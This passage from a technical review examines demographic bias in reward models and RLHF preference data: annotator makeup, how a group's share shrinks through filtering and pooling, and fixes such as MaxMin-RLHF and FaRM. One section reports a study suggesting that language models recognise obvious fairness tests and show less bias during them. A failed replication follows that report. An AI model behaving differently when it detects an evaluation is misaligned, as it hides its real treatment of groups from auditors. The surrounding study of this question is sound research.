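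The study then optimised images for the reward models' scores by adjusting the random noise from which the generator starts. The prompts, such as "a photo of a doctor working at the hospital", did not mention race. Of the images that originally showed Black people, a classifier labelled more than 80% as showing white people after optimisation for HPS or ImageReward. Optimising for PickScore increased the share of sexualised images by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. These results are more informative than the score gaps alone because they show how using the scores changes the images.

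But matched images can mislead in the same way as machine-translated text. In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (2026) lightened or darkened the skin in portraits in small steps without changing the rest of the image. The scoring model LAION-Aesthetics strongly favoured darker skin on computer-generated faces. On 210 photographs of real people, it slightly favoured lighter skin, and the effect was less than a sixth as large. The effect also reversed direction for HPSv2, a version of HPS.

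On the real photographs, LAION-Aesthetics mostly penalised making the skin either lighter or darker. Xu then changed the lightness of everything except the skin, and the penalty was about the same size. The dialect tests lack this kind of control. Without it, an auditor could easily have reported a penalty on edited images as a penalty on a particular skin colour.

Xu's results don't refute the earlier audit, as the paper notes. Skin lightness is only one part of how people perceive race, and a classifier's labels after optimisation are a different kind of evidence from small changes in score. But the earlier audit's matched images were also synthetic, so its rankings by race would be more convincing if real photographs produced the same rankings.

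### Test formats that create or hide a bias

How an auditor asks the question can also affect the result. Most of the 2026 evidence on this comes from language models that make decisions about people, and it applies only partly to reward models.

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 language models requests for financial help from people whose names suggested their race and gender. The models favoured ethnic minorities when they rated one request at a time, but put some minority groups lower when they ranked several requests together. In a third task, they divided $10,000 among the applicants. The gap between racial groups was $36 when the requests differed only in the names, and $121 when they also differed in other ways. Lukk suggests that the models detect an obvious fairness test and show less bias during it.

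Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tried to reproduce the reversal using five newer language models on hiring, lending and medical triage decisions. They found no reversal and no statistically significant difference between groups after correcting for the number of comparisons. The hiring data were precise enough to rule out a ranking penalty as large as the biggest one Lukk had reported, but the lending and triage data were not.

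Their experiment also complicates Lukk's explanation. The models always ranked identical applications equally, whether the names suggested different races or the applicants differed only in a hobby. When asked what the request was for, they usually described both kinds of comparison as a fairness test. An equal ranking may therefore mean only that the applications were equally good, and it can't show whether a model is hiding a preference or has none. The effect of being listed first was about twice as large as the largest demographic effect, although the difference could be due to chance.

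The order of the options can have a far larger effect. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, studied models that return a choice and its probability instead of writing text. Swapping two of the options changed between 0% and 73% of the choices, depending on the model. One commercial model chose "unknown" on nearly all the ambiguous questions in the stereotype test BBQ and so looked unbiased, but its probabilities for the other answers were still skewed towards the stereotypes.

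The format of a dialect test also affects its results. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), language models gave AAL tweets lower scores for positive traits and higher scores for negative ones even when they saw one tweet at a time. Showing the two dialects together increased the bias.

An ordinary reward model always returns a score, and it scores each response separately, so the order of the responses can't affect the result. Some developers instead use a language model as a judge that reads two responses together, and an audit of such a judge should run every comparison in both orders. For an ordinary reward model, the equivalent of looking at the hidden probabilities is to examine the size of the score gap as well as which response scores higher.

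It is unknown whether reward models react to obvious fairness tests. A model could do so without recognising the test if its annotators had consistently penalised responses that treated people differently by race. Such a model might score an obvious matched pair equally but still favour one group in ordinary conversations, where dialect and subject vary together. To check, auditors could put the same difference in dialect or identity into varied, realistic prompts, as Lukk did with the requests for money, and compare the results with those from the plain matched pairs.

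## Who supplies the preference data

An auditor who finds that a reward model serves one group badly will want to know whether the annotators included members of that group. Early developers answered this only partially, mostly with short voluntary surveys. The groups surveyed were small and unusual, and even a list of annotators would not show how much each group's choices counted in training.

### Surveys of early annotators

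OpenAI surveyed its InstructGPT contractors, and 19 of about 40 replied. Ouyang and colleagues report that 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, or four, four and three people. About three quarters were under 35, nobody was 65 or over, and 17 of the 19 had a university degree. Ten called themselves Southeast Asian, but the survey seems to have had no South Asian option, so the ten probably include some of the Bangladeshis. The makeup of OpenAI's annotators can evidently change a great deal between projects. Two years earlier, the company had surveyed 21 annotators for a project on summarising text, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), and they were more likely to be white and American than the InstructGPT respondents.

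The annotators for Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot, all lived in the UK and spoke English as their first language. According to *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), 81% were white, close to the share in the 2021 census of England and Wales. But only 3% were 65 or over, compared with nearly a fifth of the UK population.

Anthropic recruited crowdworkers, mostly in the US. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes a project in which 324 people tried to provoke harmful responses. In a survey, 79% identified as white, which the paper calls a slight over-representation compared with the census figure of 75.8%. But the census figure includes Hispanic people who identify as white, and without them it was about 59%. If the survey listed Hispanic as a separate ethnicity, white people were much more over-represented than the paper suggests.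 Because the survey was anonymous, Anthropic couldn't test whether people's backgrounds affected their work.

OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, had far more contributors, with over 13,500 volunteers. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) surveyed them through an announcement on the chat platform Discord, and 270 people, about 2%, responded. *OpenAssistant Conversations* reports that 89.1% of these respondents were male and that their median age was 26. The project covered 35 languages, but English and Spanish dominated, Spanish because well-known figures in the Spanish machine learning community had publicised the project.

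Older people are scarce in all the projects that reported age. They are also scarce in a more recent study, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), where 44% of the 1,095 participants were 18 to 30 and 4% were over 60. This is especially concerning because the evidence that groups prefer different chatbots is stronger for age than for most other traits.

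### What researchers leave out

Many researchers still publish little about their annotators. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 language technology papers published between 2018 and 2025. Authors frequently reported how they recruited annotators and how much the annotators annotated, but often left out demographics, language proficiency and pay, especially in studies that evaluated models. Reporting improved over the period but remained uneven.

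The scoring system in this audit may be too lenient for preference data. It calls for demographics only for tasks about subjective language or social meaning, such as hate speech. Comparing two chatbot responses could easily fall outside that category, even though the choice is entirely subjective. The audit also covers research papers, not companies' private datasets. According to Lambert's textbook, even the split between human and AI annotations is not public for the latest commercial models.

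### Counting people, judgements and prompts

To find out whether a group is under-represented, an auditor needs three counts: how many of its members were annotators, how many judgements they supplied, and how many of the prompts came from the group. The auditor then divides each share by the group's share of a stated reference population:

representation ratio = group's share of the data / group's share of the reference population

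A ratio of 1 means that a group is represented in proportion to its share of the reference population. The obvious choice for that population is the product's users, but *Learning to summarize from human feedback* argues for including groups that the model will affect, some of whose members may never use it.

The table shows an invented dataset for a chatbot where 20% of users are over 55. Annotators over 55 judged 20 pairs each, and the other annotators judged 120 each.

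| Count | Over 55 | Everyone else | Share from over-55s | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 80 | 20% | 1.0 |
| Judgements | 400 | 9,600 | 4% | 0.2 |
| Prompts | 150 | 850 | 15% | 0.75 |

The standard loss gives every comparison the same weight, so people over 55 on this panel have a fifth of the influence that their share of users would give them. A developer who published only the number of people in each group could still truthfully describe the panel as representative.

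Real datasets can be at least as lopsided. Anthropic reports in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) that roughly 20 crowdworkers had supplied about 80% of its data when it first reviewed their work. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk also produced data much faster than those on Upwork, another hiring platform, and eventually supplied about 80% of the datasets. When developers pay by the task, as Anthropic did on Mechanical Turk, fast workers with plenty of free time gain influence over the reward model.

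A simple way to describe this concentration is the effective number of annotators:

effective number = 1 / Σ s_i²

where s_i is annotator i's share of the judgements. If 100 people contribute equally, the effective number is 100. If 20 people each supply 4% of the data, their squared shares add up to 0.032, so the effective number can't exceed 31, however many people supply the rest. With so few people, small groups easily disappear. A group that makes up 5% of a workforce has a 36% chance of having nobody among 20 workers chosen at random.

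Prompts need a separate count because they may come from different people than the annotations do. About 80% of the prompts in InstructGPT's reward model training set came from OpenAI's customers, and contractors wrote the rest. OpenAI limited each organisation to about 200 prompts, which kept heavy users from dominating. Ouyang and colleagues estimate that at least 96% of the data was in English. Bangladeshi contractors therefore helped choose the preferred responses, but mostly to questions that OpenAI's customers had asked in English. An auditor who counted only the annotators would overestimate how much the data reflected life in Bangladesh.

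### How a group's share shrinks

A group can lose influence at several stages, starting with recruitment. Anthropic tried the general and international workforce on Mechanical Turk but went back to US workers with Amazon's "master" qualification because the wider pool's data seemed considerably worse. It based this judgment on spot checks and did no systematic study. Developers can also face legal limits on correcting imbalances in who they hire. OpenAI said it couldn't hire by demographic criteria, so it asked candidates which cultural groups' sensitive speech they felt comfortable identifying.

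According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), annotators are supposed to have a suitable education and excellent English. These requirements make sense for judging an essay, but they exclude many people who use chatbots because they struggle to write English.

Developers then test candidates, often for agreement with the developer. OpenAI used a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with its own researchers on both ranking responses and flagging sensitive text. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes a stricter test, open only to experienced crowdworkers in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. The researchers rejected anyone who significantly disagreed with other workers on more than 20% of items, or whose ratings on 17 tasks differed by more than one point from those of one of the paper's authors. Fifty-six people qualified.

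A modest difference in taste can have a large effect on who passes. Suppose that 20% of candidates belong to group B, and that every candidate has to match a researcher on at least 15 of 20 comparisons. If the other candidates match the researcher 80% of the time on average, and don't differ much among themselves, about 80% of them pass. If members of B match 70% of the time, only 42% pass. B's share then falls from 20% of the candidates to 11% of the annotators without anyone intending to exclude them.

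Developers have a good reason to filter annotators, because some people click at random to get paid. But low agreement with experts can come from either carelessness or different tastes. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, describes keeping only annotators who agree closely with experts, and attributes models' Western views to a lack of diverse annotators. Filtering by agreement may contribute to that lack of diversity. A better test would show candidates some pairs of responses twice. Someone who disagrees with the experts but makes the same choices both times is unlikely to be clicking at random.

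Anthropic spot-checked the quality of crowdworkers' writing instead of their agreement with its researchers. The researchers later found that they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, so the average worker might have failed OpenAI's test, although the two companies used different material. Checking writing leaves more room for unusual preferences, but it favours people who write in a way the researchers admire. Anthropic also dropped comparisons in which the worker had expressed only the weakest preference. A group whose members tend to avoid strong answers would lose more of its judgements this way.

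Merging votes can reduce a group's influence further. Suppose that everyone in B prefers one response and everyone else prefers the other. With one randomly chosen annotator per pair, B's choice wins 11% of the time after the qualification test. If the developer instead takes the majority of three votes, B's choice wins only when at least two of the three annotators come from B, which happens about 4% of the time. OpenAI collected one label per comparison to save money, which preserved more of the minority's choices than a majority vote would have. OpenAssistant merged conflicting rankings with a variant of Tideman's method, which builds a ranking from the majority's choice on each pair, so the released ranks show which message won overall but not how many people disagreed.

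### Users who adapt or leave

Developers could learn from their users' feedback instead of hiring and testing annotators. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (2024) argues that feedback became much more diverse once OpenAI let all its users, in 193 countries, supply it. But many users who can give feedback may not, and the paper doesn't count those who do. Research on speech recognition suggests two ways in which badly served users could be missing from the feedback data.

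Some people respond to speech recognition errors by changing how they speak. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, asked 30 African Americans to keep a two-week diary of their experiences with voice technology. All but two (93%) said they modified their speech to be understood, in ways that included avoiding slang and speaking unusually clearly. That percentage can't be applied to African Americans in general, because the study admitted only people who already believed that errors happened because of how they spoke.

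Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, surveyed a broader group of 215 people from four communities, including Black speakers in Atlanta and Native American speakers in Tucson. When a system misunderstood them, 83% repeated themselves. One Gulf Coast participant said of voice assistants, "I put on my white voice when I use it."

If people change how they speak so that a speech recognition system understands them, a company that collects their recordings would get too little of the speech its system handles badly. Chatbot users could adapt in a similar way by writing prompts in mainstream English because they expect better answers. Their feedback would then reveal little about how the model handles their group's usual way of writing, and counting how many members of the group gave feedback would not reveal the problem.

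Speakers also give up. In Liang and Wassink's survey, 50% of participants said they stopped using the technology when it failed, with rates ranging from 36% on the Gulf Coast to 80% in Tucson. Liang and Wassink describe this as complete discontinuation, but all the participants reported using voice technology regularly, so many must have meant they gave up on a task or a product. The survey also had no comparison group of mainstream speakers, who abandon voice assistants too.

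If 20% of a chatbot's users belong to a group it serves badly, and half of that group leaves while everyone else stays, the group makes up 11% of the remaining users. Its members who stayed are probably the ones who minded least, so average satisfaction could rise. Feedback could also overstate dissatisfaction, since annoyed users may click thumbs-down more often than contented users click thumbs-up. Neither study examined chatbots, so a developer would have to check for these biases by comparing the people who give feedback with everyone who signed up, including those who left.

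People who give up may still be willing to help. About 76% of Liang and Wassink's participants said they would provide voice samples to improve recognition, and 7% refused. Study volunteers are probably more willing than most people, but the result suggests that developers could recruit some of the missing users by asking them directly.

### Labels written by AI models

When an AI model chooses the preferred response, there is no human annotator to count. GPT-4 supplied the preference data for Starling, for example, so a demographic table for that dataset would be empty. Leaving AI labels out of the count would be misleading. If a model supplied half of a dataset's labels and the human half was perfectly representative, every group would have supplied only half the judgements its ratio implied. Developers should therefore report AI labels as a separate category, with the model's name and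 instructions.

AI labels may also be more uniform than human ones, because a single model can repeat the same leaning across a million comparisons, while the different tastes of forty contractors partly cancel out. An auditor can measure that leaning by asking people from each group to judge a sample of the same pairs and calculating how often the AI's label matches their choices. The test and its agreement ceilings are the same as for a reward model, and the auditor can run it before any training.

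### Leanings that no annotator chose

Some of what a reward model favours may be a side effect of its training data. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score one-word answers to the question of what is the greatest thing ever. They tested every word and word fragment in each model's vocabulary, up to about 256,000 per model. In the two models whose results the paper shows in full detail, words for Black and gay people were among the lowest-scoring answers, alongside violent words in one model and fragments of computer code in the other.

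The researchers also compared the models' rankings with those from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. Out of roughly 7,500 items, visitors ranked "Black people" about 200th, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. Visitors ranked "Human sexual activity" 45th, and the models ranked it 5,913th. The site's visitors are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures as well as words, so these gaps are only a rough guide to how the models differ from people.

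Christian and colleagues suggest that identity words often appear in responses that annotators reject as harmful, and that reward models learn to penalise the words themselves. They didn't test this, but it is plausible and would explain how a reward model could acquire a bias that none of its annotators had. Black and white annotators might all reject the same racist responses, and the model might still learn to penalise any mention of Black people. Recruiting more Black annotators would not help if they rejected the same responses.

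Other leanings come from the language model on which the reward model is built. The 2025 study found signs of this, but the base model's effect was only marginally significant after the researchers accounted for each model's developer, size and RewardBench ranking. Their 2026 follow-up, which compared reward models built on Gemma and Llama, provides much better evidence. Christian and colleagues traced the Gemma models' leaning towards words about relationships, and the Llama models' towards words about achievement and freedom, back to the language models themselves. A small Gemma model and a small Llama model already ranked these words differently by probability before any preference training. To compare the later versions, which developers had tuned to follow instructions, the researchers used the score

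½ (p + q) · (log q − log p)

where p and q are the probabilities that the tuned Gemma and Llama models give to a word. If Gemma gives a word 10% and Llama 30%, the score is 0.2 × 1.1 = 0.22. Multiplying by the average probability keeps words that neither model would ever use from dominating the results. In all 21 pairings of these tuned models, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love", and the difference generally grew with the size of the models.

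The researchers then trained pairs of reward models on identical preference data to see whether the difference would disappear. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. About 100,000 comparisons from another dataset largely removed the difference between reward models built on Llama and Gemma, but those built on Qwen, a Chinese language model, still differed from both.

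These reward models had only 2 or 3 billion parameters, and the researchers trained just a small set of added parameters, so full training might remove more of the inherited leaning. The researchers also measured values in single words, not agreement with any group of people, so it is unknown how much the choice of base model contributes to agreement gaps between groups.

An auditor could test whether the base model affects a group's shortfall by training two reward models on the same preference data, each from a different base model, and calculating each group's shortfall under both. Suppose older people had a shortfall of 8 points with one base model and 3 with the other, and the difference persisted when the auditor repeated the training. The annotators could not explain the 5-point difference, because they were the same people for both models.

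## Whether changing the data closes the gap

Recruiting more annotators from a badly served group gives that group more weight in the training data and gives the reward model more examples of what its members like. The added weight matters where the groups disagree, and there it helps one group at the other's expense, but the added examples can help even where everyone agrees.

### Pooled votes on one pair

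Suppose that members of group A prefer y1 to y2 with probability 0.7 and members of group B with probability 0.1. If B supplies a share s of the judgements, the pooled share that prefers y1 is

p = (1 − s) · 0.7 + s · 0.1 = 0.7 − 0.6s

Let d be the score of y1 minus the score of y2. The average loss on this pair is −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d)), and its slope is σ(d) − p. The loss is therefore lowest when σ(d) = p, which means

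d = log(p / (1 − p))

Here d is the log-odds of the pooled preference p. When B's share is 20%, p is 0.58, d is 0.32, and y1 ranks first. At a share of one third, p is 0.5 and the responses tie. Above one third, y2 ranks first.

If B makes up 40% of the users but supplied only 20% of the judgements, under-representation caused the ranking. Raising B's share of the data to 40% lowers p to 0.46 and puts y2 first, so the share of users who get the response they prefer rises from 46% to 54%. If B makes up 20% of the users, the data already match the population and B is outvoted. This is a preference conflict, and proportional sampling leaves B with an agreement rate of 10%. The developer could put y2 first by collecting more than a third of the judgements from B, but then only 42% of all users would get the response they prefer.

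The preference data, the scores and the 60-point agreement gap are the same in both cases. An auditor can tell the cases apart only by knowing who the users are.

A change in B's share can also matter without changing the ranking. Raising the share from 5% to 30% leaves y1 first but cuts the score difference from 0.71 to 0.08. Suppose a language model gives the two responses equally often before training with a KL penalty and β = 5. After training, it would give y1 97% of the time if B's share were 5%, and 60% of the time if it were 30%.

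*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves that the same averaging happens with any number of groups. It also shows that the smaller a group's share, the further the fitted reward model must be from one fitted to that group alone. But real reward models carry over what they learn from one prompt to similar ones instead of fitting each pair separately, so B's votes on other prompts also affect this pair.

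### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions they received. The paper proves that if every pair of responses is equally likely to be compared, a reward model fitted to the pooled choices ranks responses by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. A response's Borda count is the average probability that it beats the other responses.

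The majority always wins when annotators compare only two responses, but it can lose when there are three. Suppose that 60% of annotators rank the responses y1, y2, y3 and the other 40% rank them y2, y3, y1. Then y1 beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its count is 0.6. y2 has a higher count, 0.7, because it beats y1 40% of the time and y3 always. The reward model therefore puts y2 first, although most annotators prefer y1. Adding y3 reduces the share of judgements the second group needs for y2 to come first from more than half to more than a third. So the choice of responses to compare can change whose preferences win, even if the annotators stay the same.

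Siththaranjan and colleagues note that annotators may also gain by misreporting their preferences. If everyone in the 60% group falsely ranked y2 last, y1 would win.

Pooling also hides how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, US government aid for students from low-income families, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less. Suppose mentioning them is worth 10 points to the 20% of users who need the information and takes 1 point away from everyone else. The average benefit is 1.2 points per user, yet 80% of the comparisons favor leaving the grants out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone. Even a perfectly representative sample of annotators therefore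 wouldn't solve this problem, and the developer would have to ask people how much each response matters to them.

### Newer and larger speech recognisers

Speech researchers have had longer to see whether gaps close on their own as systems improve. Metzger and colleagues ran their 16 systems on eight datasets and measured the difference in word error rate (WER) between a standard accent and the accent with the highest average WER. The average gap ranged from 9 points, for Irish speakers compared with speakers from southern England, to 26 points, for Vietnamese speakers of English compared with mainstream American speakers.

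The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight datasets. In one of these, the Irish comparison, it grew again with the latest releases, and the newest system's gap was back to the average for the whole period. WER also rose sharply for some groups with newer systems. On one set of short sentences, WER for speakers whose first language is Nkore, spoken in Uganda, was 65 points higher with Meta's MMS than with an earlier OpenAI system.

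The developers rarely checked for this. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations in their technical reports considered accent, and four of the ten model families had no such evaluations. MMS was meant to cover many more languages, so its developers had other priorities, but they could have noticed the setback if they had tested more accents.

With 16 systems, a correlation between release date and gap has to be about 0.5 to be significant, so the study could have missed moderate progress. The systems also come from different developers and differ in much more than size. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) compares several sizes of the same recogniser, so it isolates the effect of size better. The table shows the highest group WER divided by the lowest, first for ethnic groups in Fair-Speech and then for accents in Common Voice, a collection of volunteers'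 recordings.

| Recogniser, smallest to largest | Ethnic groups | Accents |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper small, medium, large-v3 | 4.04, 3.28, 3.13 | 3.23, 3.15, 5.34 |
| Qwen3-ASR 0.6B, 1.7B | 3.68, 3.03 | 2.72, 1.82 |
| Granite-Speech 2B, 8B | 2.53, 2.28 | 3.30, 3.74 |

The WER ratio between ethnic groups fell as models got larger in all three families, but it never came close to 1. Black speakers had the highest WER in all nine recognisers the study tested. The gap between accents was wider in the largest Whisper and Granite models than in the smallest ones. Whisper large-v3 often invented text when transcribing Indian-accented speech, in one case repeating "the 1st day of". It also encodes sound differently from the smaller versions, so its size may not be the cause.

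These ratios can be misleading. Qwen3-ASR 1.7B had a WER of 8.5% for Black speakers, the lowest of the nine models, and 2.8% for white speakers. Whisper large-v3 had WERs of 10.3% and 9.4%, and Ginjala and colleagues conclude that scaling narrowed Whisper's ethnicity gap. But Whisper's ratio of 3.13 implies that its best-served group had a WER of about 3.3%. The gap between Black and white speakers is therefore small mainly because Whisper did badly on white speakers, and Black speakers would still be better off with Qwen3-ASR.

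Speakers in Fair-Speech worded their own commands, so differences in wording may contribute to the ethnic gaps. Ginjala and colleagues also treat the dataset as if everyone had read the same sentences.

### Targeted speech data

In *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English with Audio Classification*, Garg, Huo and colleagues at Google (2023) tried to reduce a gap by choosing the training data. They trained a classifier on CORAAL, YouTube and Common Voice recordings to recognise African American Language (AAL) by its sound. They report that only 5% of the recogniser's original human-transcribed voice searches came from southern states, and that the classifier labelled only 2% of those as AAL.

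The researchers used it to search a much larger collection of untranscribed recordings from the South and the 70 largest metropolitan areas. The search found about 8.4 million likely AAL utterances, 1.8% of the collection. They transcribed these with a larger recogniser, then continued training the original recogniser on the transcribed utterances.

WER on AAL fell from 6.5% to 6.0%, while WER on mainstream English stayed at 5.2%, so the gap shrank from 1.3 points to 0.8. Garg and colleagues measure the gap relative to the mainstream rate. By that measure it fell from 25% to 15.4%, a reduction they give as 38.9% in one place and 38.5% in another. On a second test set, from the 70 metropolitan areas, the relative gap fell by only 15%.

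They also repeated the test with identical two- and three-word phrases from the 2020 audit. The relative gap nearly halved, from 75% to 38.5%, partly because the mainstream WER rose slightly. If it had stayed at 1.2%, the gap would have been 50%.

Garg and colleagues argue that careful selection matters more than quantity. Training on 3 million southern utterances left a gap of 10.9%, compared with 16.7% for 5.5 million from the metropolitan areas. But the southern data also raised mainstream WER from 5.2% to 5.5%, which makes the gap look smaller without improving recognition for anyone. AAL speakers' WER was 6.1% with the southern data and 6.3% with the metropolitan data. On the metropolitan test set it was 6.4% with either, so the advantage of the southern data may be limited to southern speech.

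The evidence that targeted data helped AAL speakers is good but not conclusive. The same classifier chose both the training and the test utterances, so the improvement may not extend to AAL that the classifier misses, as the researchers acknowledge. They also didn't report a comparison with the same amount of extra training on randomly chosen speech. Still, a small amount of relevant data reduced the gap with almost no loss of accuracy for other speakers, whereas larger recognisers mostly reduced errors without removing the gap.

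A developer of a reward model can't count on the same result, because preferences can conflict in a way that correct transcripts can't. Google could also use a machine to label the new recordings, because each had a correct transcript that a better recogniser could approximate. But no existing model can reliably supply the choices of a group whose preferences nobody has collected.

### Correcting the scores

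Li and colleagues propose a correction, FaRM, that evens out the scores of responses written in different groups' voices without adding human judgements. The table shows its effect on two reward models. The first row is the agreement gap in percentage points, averaged over nine traits, and the other rows are scores on a standard benchmark.

| Measure | Gemma 2B, before and after | Llama 3.2 3B, before and after |
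|---|---|---|
| Average agreement gap | 5.9, 3.4 | 5.5, 3.1 |
| Chat | 94.4, 88.8 | 91.6, 81.8 |
| Hard chat | 40.8, 37.8 | 84.9, 73.9 |
| Safety | 49.9, 45.4 | 92.7, 87.5 |
| Reasoning | 76.4, 71.1 | 94.5, 86.1 |

Both gaps fell by more than 40%, but every benchmark score also fell. When a reward model becomes less accurate, its agreement with everyone moves towards 50%, which shrinks the differences between groups. The Llama model lost about a fifth of its margin over chance on the benchmark. If it lost as much on people's choices, this alone could explain nearly half of the reduction. But Li and colleagues report that agreement rose for groups that the model had served badly. If so, lost accuracy can't explain the whole reduction.

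FaRM's gaps are also smaller than we would expect from chance alone. The rough estimates given earlier, averaged over the nine traits, imply that a model that serves everyone equally well would still show a gap of 4.3 points. Either that figure is too high or FaRM's result is partly luck. Luck is plausible because Li and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and reported the version that did best on the test data.

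### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues change the language model's training objective and leave the scores as they are. Their method, MaxMin-RLHF, fits a separate reward model to each group. At every step, it trains the language model to increase the reward of the group whose reward is currently lowest. If the annotators' groups are unknown, an algorithm alternates between assigning annotators to clusters and refitting each cluster's reward model.

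They tested MaxMin on three pairs of groups with conflicting preferences, using GPT-4 to play the annotators. For the first pair, GPT-4 as a judge preferred MaxMin's responses to the original model's 57.5% of the time by the majority's standards and 60% by the minority's. With a single reward model trained on ten majority annotators for every minority one, the figures were 55% and 45%. So MaxMin seemed to help the minority without hurting the majority. But there were only 50 test prompts, so each figure has a standard error of about 7 points. The better evidence is that the minority's result was at least 9 points higher with MaxMin in all three pairs.

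People who disagree more sharply should expect a cost. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* warns that minimising the worst group's loss often harms average performance. The 2024 paper proposes minimising a mixture instead:

(1 − χ) · (weighted average of the groups' losses) + χ · (largest group loss)

Here χ ranges from 0 to 1. Setting it to 0 gives ordinary training if the weights are the groups' data shares, while setting it to 1 means only the worst-off group counts.

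At χ = 1, the pair with preferences of 0.7 and 0.1 gives B the larger loss if the scores favour y1, and A the larger loss if they favour y2. The larger loss is lowest when the two responses have equal scores, whatever the size of each group. A single reward model trained this way on many such pairs would no longer score A's choices higher, but it would hardly score B's higher either.

When A splits 90/10 on a pair and B splits 60/40 in the same direction, the method fits B exactly and underestimates the strength of A's preference. B is the "worst-off" group only because its members disagree more, which lowers its agreement ceiling. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, prove a related result for MaxMin, where the group with the lowest reward is the one whose ideal responses vary most. That group isn't necessarily the one the developer neglected.

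Mukherjee and colleagues also found that MaxMin works poorly for small minorities. Under MaxMin, a group's size doesn't affect how much weight its preferences get, but a small group's reward model still has little data to learn from. In their simulation with film reviews, the minority's score was 0.59 when it supplied 1% of the data and 0.67 when it supplied 20%, compared with 0.81 when the method used the true preferences. Since the minority's preferences had the same weight throughout, the rise from 0.59 to 0.67 must come from having more examples.

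Their alternative learns common features from everyone's data and gives each group its own weights on them. At a 1% share, this raised the minority's score to 0.69. On mathematics problems, it helped at shares of up to 10% but did slightly worse than MaxMin at 15% and 20%. MaxMin's own scores on these problems fell from 0.24 at a 1% share to 0.14 at 5%, which suggests that the results vary a lot between training runs. The groups in both tasks were formulas, such as one that gives 70% weight to positive sentiment and 30% to brevity. Mukherjee and colleagues built a shared preference into these formulas. Their method depends on such overlap, and real groups may have less of it.

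### Several reward models or a range of scores

Another approach is to use a set of reward models instead of forcing every preference into one score. Halpern and colleagues propose a way to do this without knowing who the annotators are. On the pair that pooled to 0.58, models with 58% of the total weight would favour y1, matching the split among annotators. If the developer then trains a language model on each reward model and picks one of those language models at random for every request, B gets its preferred response 44% of the time instead of 10%. A's rate falls from 70% to 53%, and the average over all annotators falls from 58% to 51%.

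The average needn't fall if users can choose among the language models or see several answers at once. But the models in the set don't correspond to groups. If 58% of annotators favour the first response on each of two pairs, the pooled data don't show whether the same people were in both majorities. Halpern and colleagues therefore don't try to identify hidden groups. An auditor who wants to know which of the models suits B still needs judgements from people known to belong to B.

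Siththaranjan and colleagues instead have one reward model predict a range of scores for each response. In one version, it outputs a mean and a variance, where a high variance suggests that something missing from the input affects how people judge the response. They summarise this over all responses as

r² = (variance of the means) / (variance of the means + average variance)

A low r² indicates a lot of hidden context. This was tested on Anthropic data in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined.

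The new method then ranked responses by the bottom 1% of their predicted range, which penalises anything that some annotators might strongly dislike. A standard reward model trained on the combined data rated the harmful response higher for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. The best version of the new method did so for 13%, and its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model. The loss of accuracy is small, but the experiment combined two sets of instructions, not two demographic groups. An auditor also can't use a low r² to identify which group the model serves badly.

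In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that comparisons don't determine these means and variances. Under this model, the probability that people prefer y1 is

Φ((m1 − m2) / √(v1 + v2))

where m and v are each response's mean and variance and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling both means and quadrupling both variances gives the same probability. If the multiplier is the same for every prompt, r² doesn't change either, but nothing in the comparisons stops it from differing between prompts.

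Fang and colleagues set the scale with two extra labels per response, which record whether its quality is above a low and a high threshold. They report better reward models on four datasets where annotators often disagree. However, they took the labels from other reward models and AI judges, which could introduce those models' biases. A developer concerned about a particular group would do better to collect the labels from its members.

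### Retraining at several group shares

The most direct way to find out why a reward model serves group B badly is to retrain it with different amounts of B's data. The auditor could keep the total number of comparisons fixed and raise B's share from 5% to 100% in steps. A second series would keep B's share fixed and increase the total, and a third would repeat some of the runs with a different base model. All three series should use the same test pairs, judged by enough people from both groups to estimate ceilings. The table shows the results each cause would produce.

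| Cause | B's share rises | Both groups supply more data | New base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data | B's shortfall shrinks, even on pairs where the majorities agree | B's shortfall shrinks | Little change |
| Preference conflict | B's shortfall shrinks and A's grows, on pairs where the majorities differ | No lasting change | Little change |
| Pretrained model | Some shortfall remains even at 100% | Shortfall shrinks slowly or not at all | Shortfall changes |

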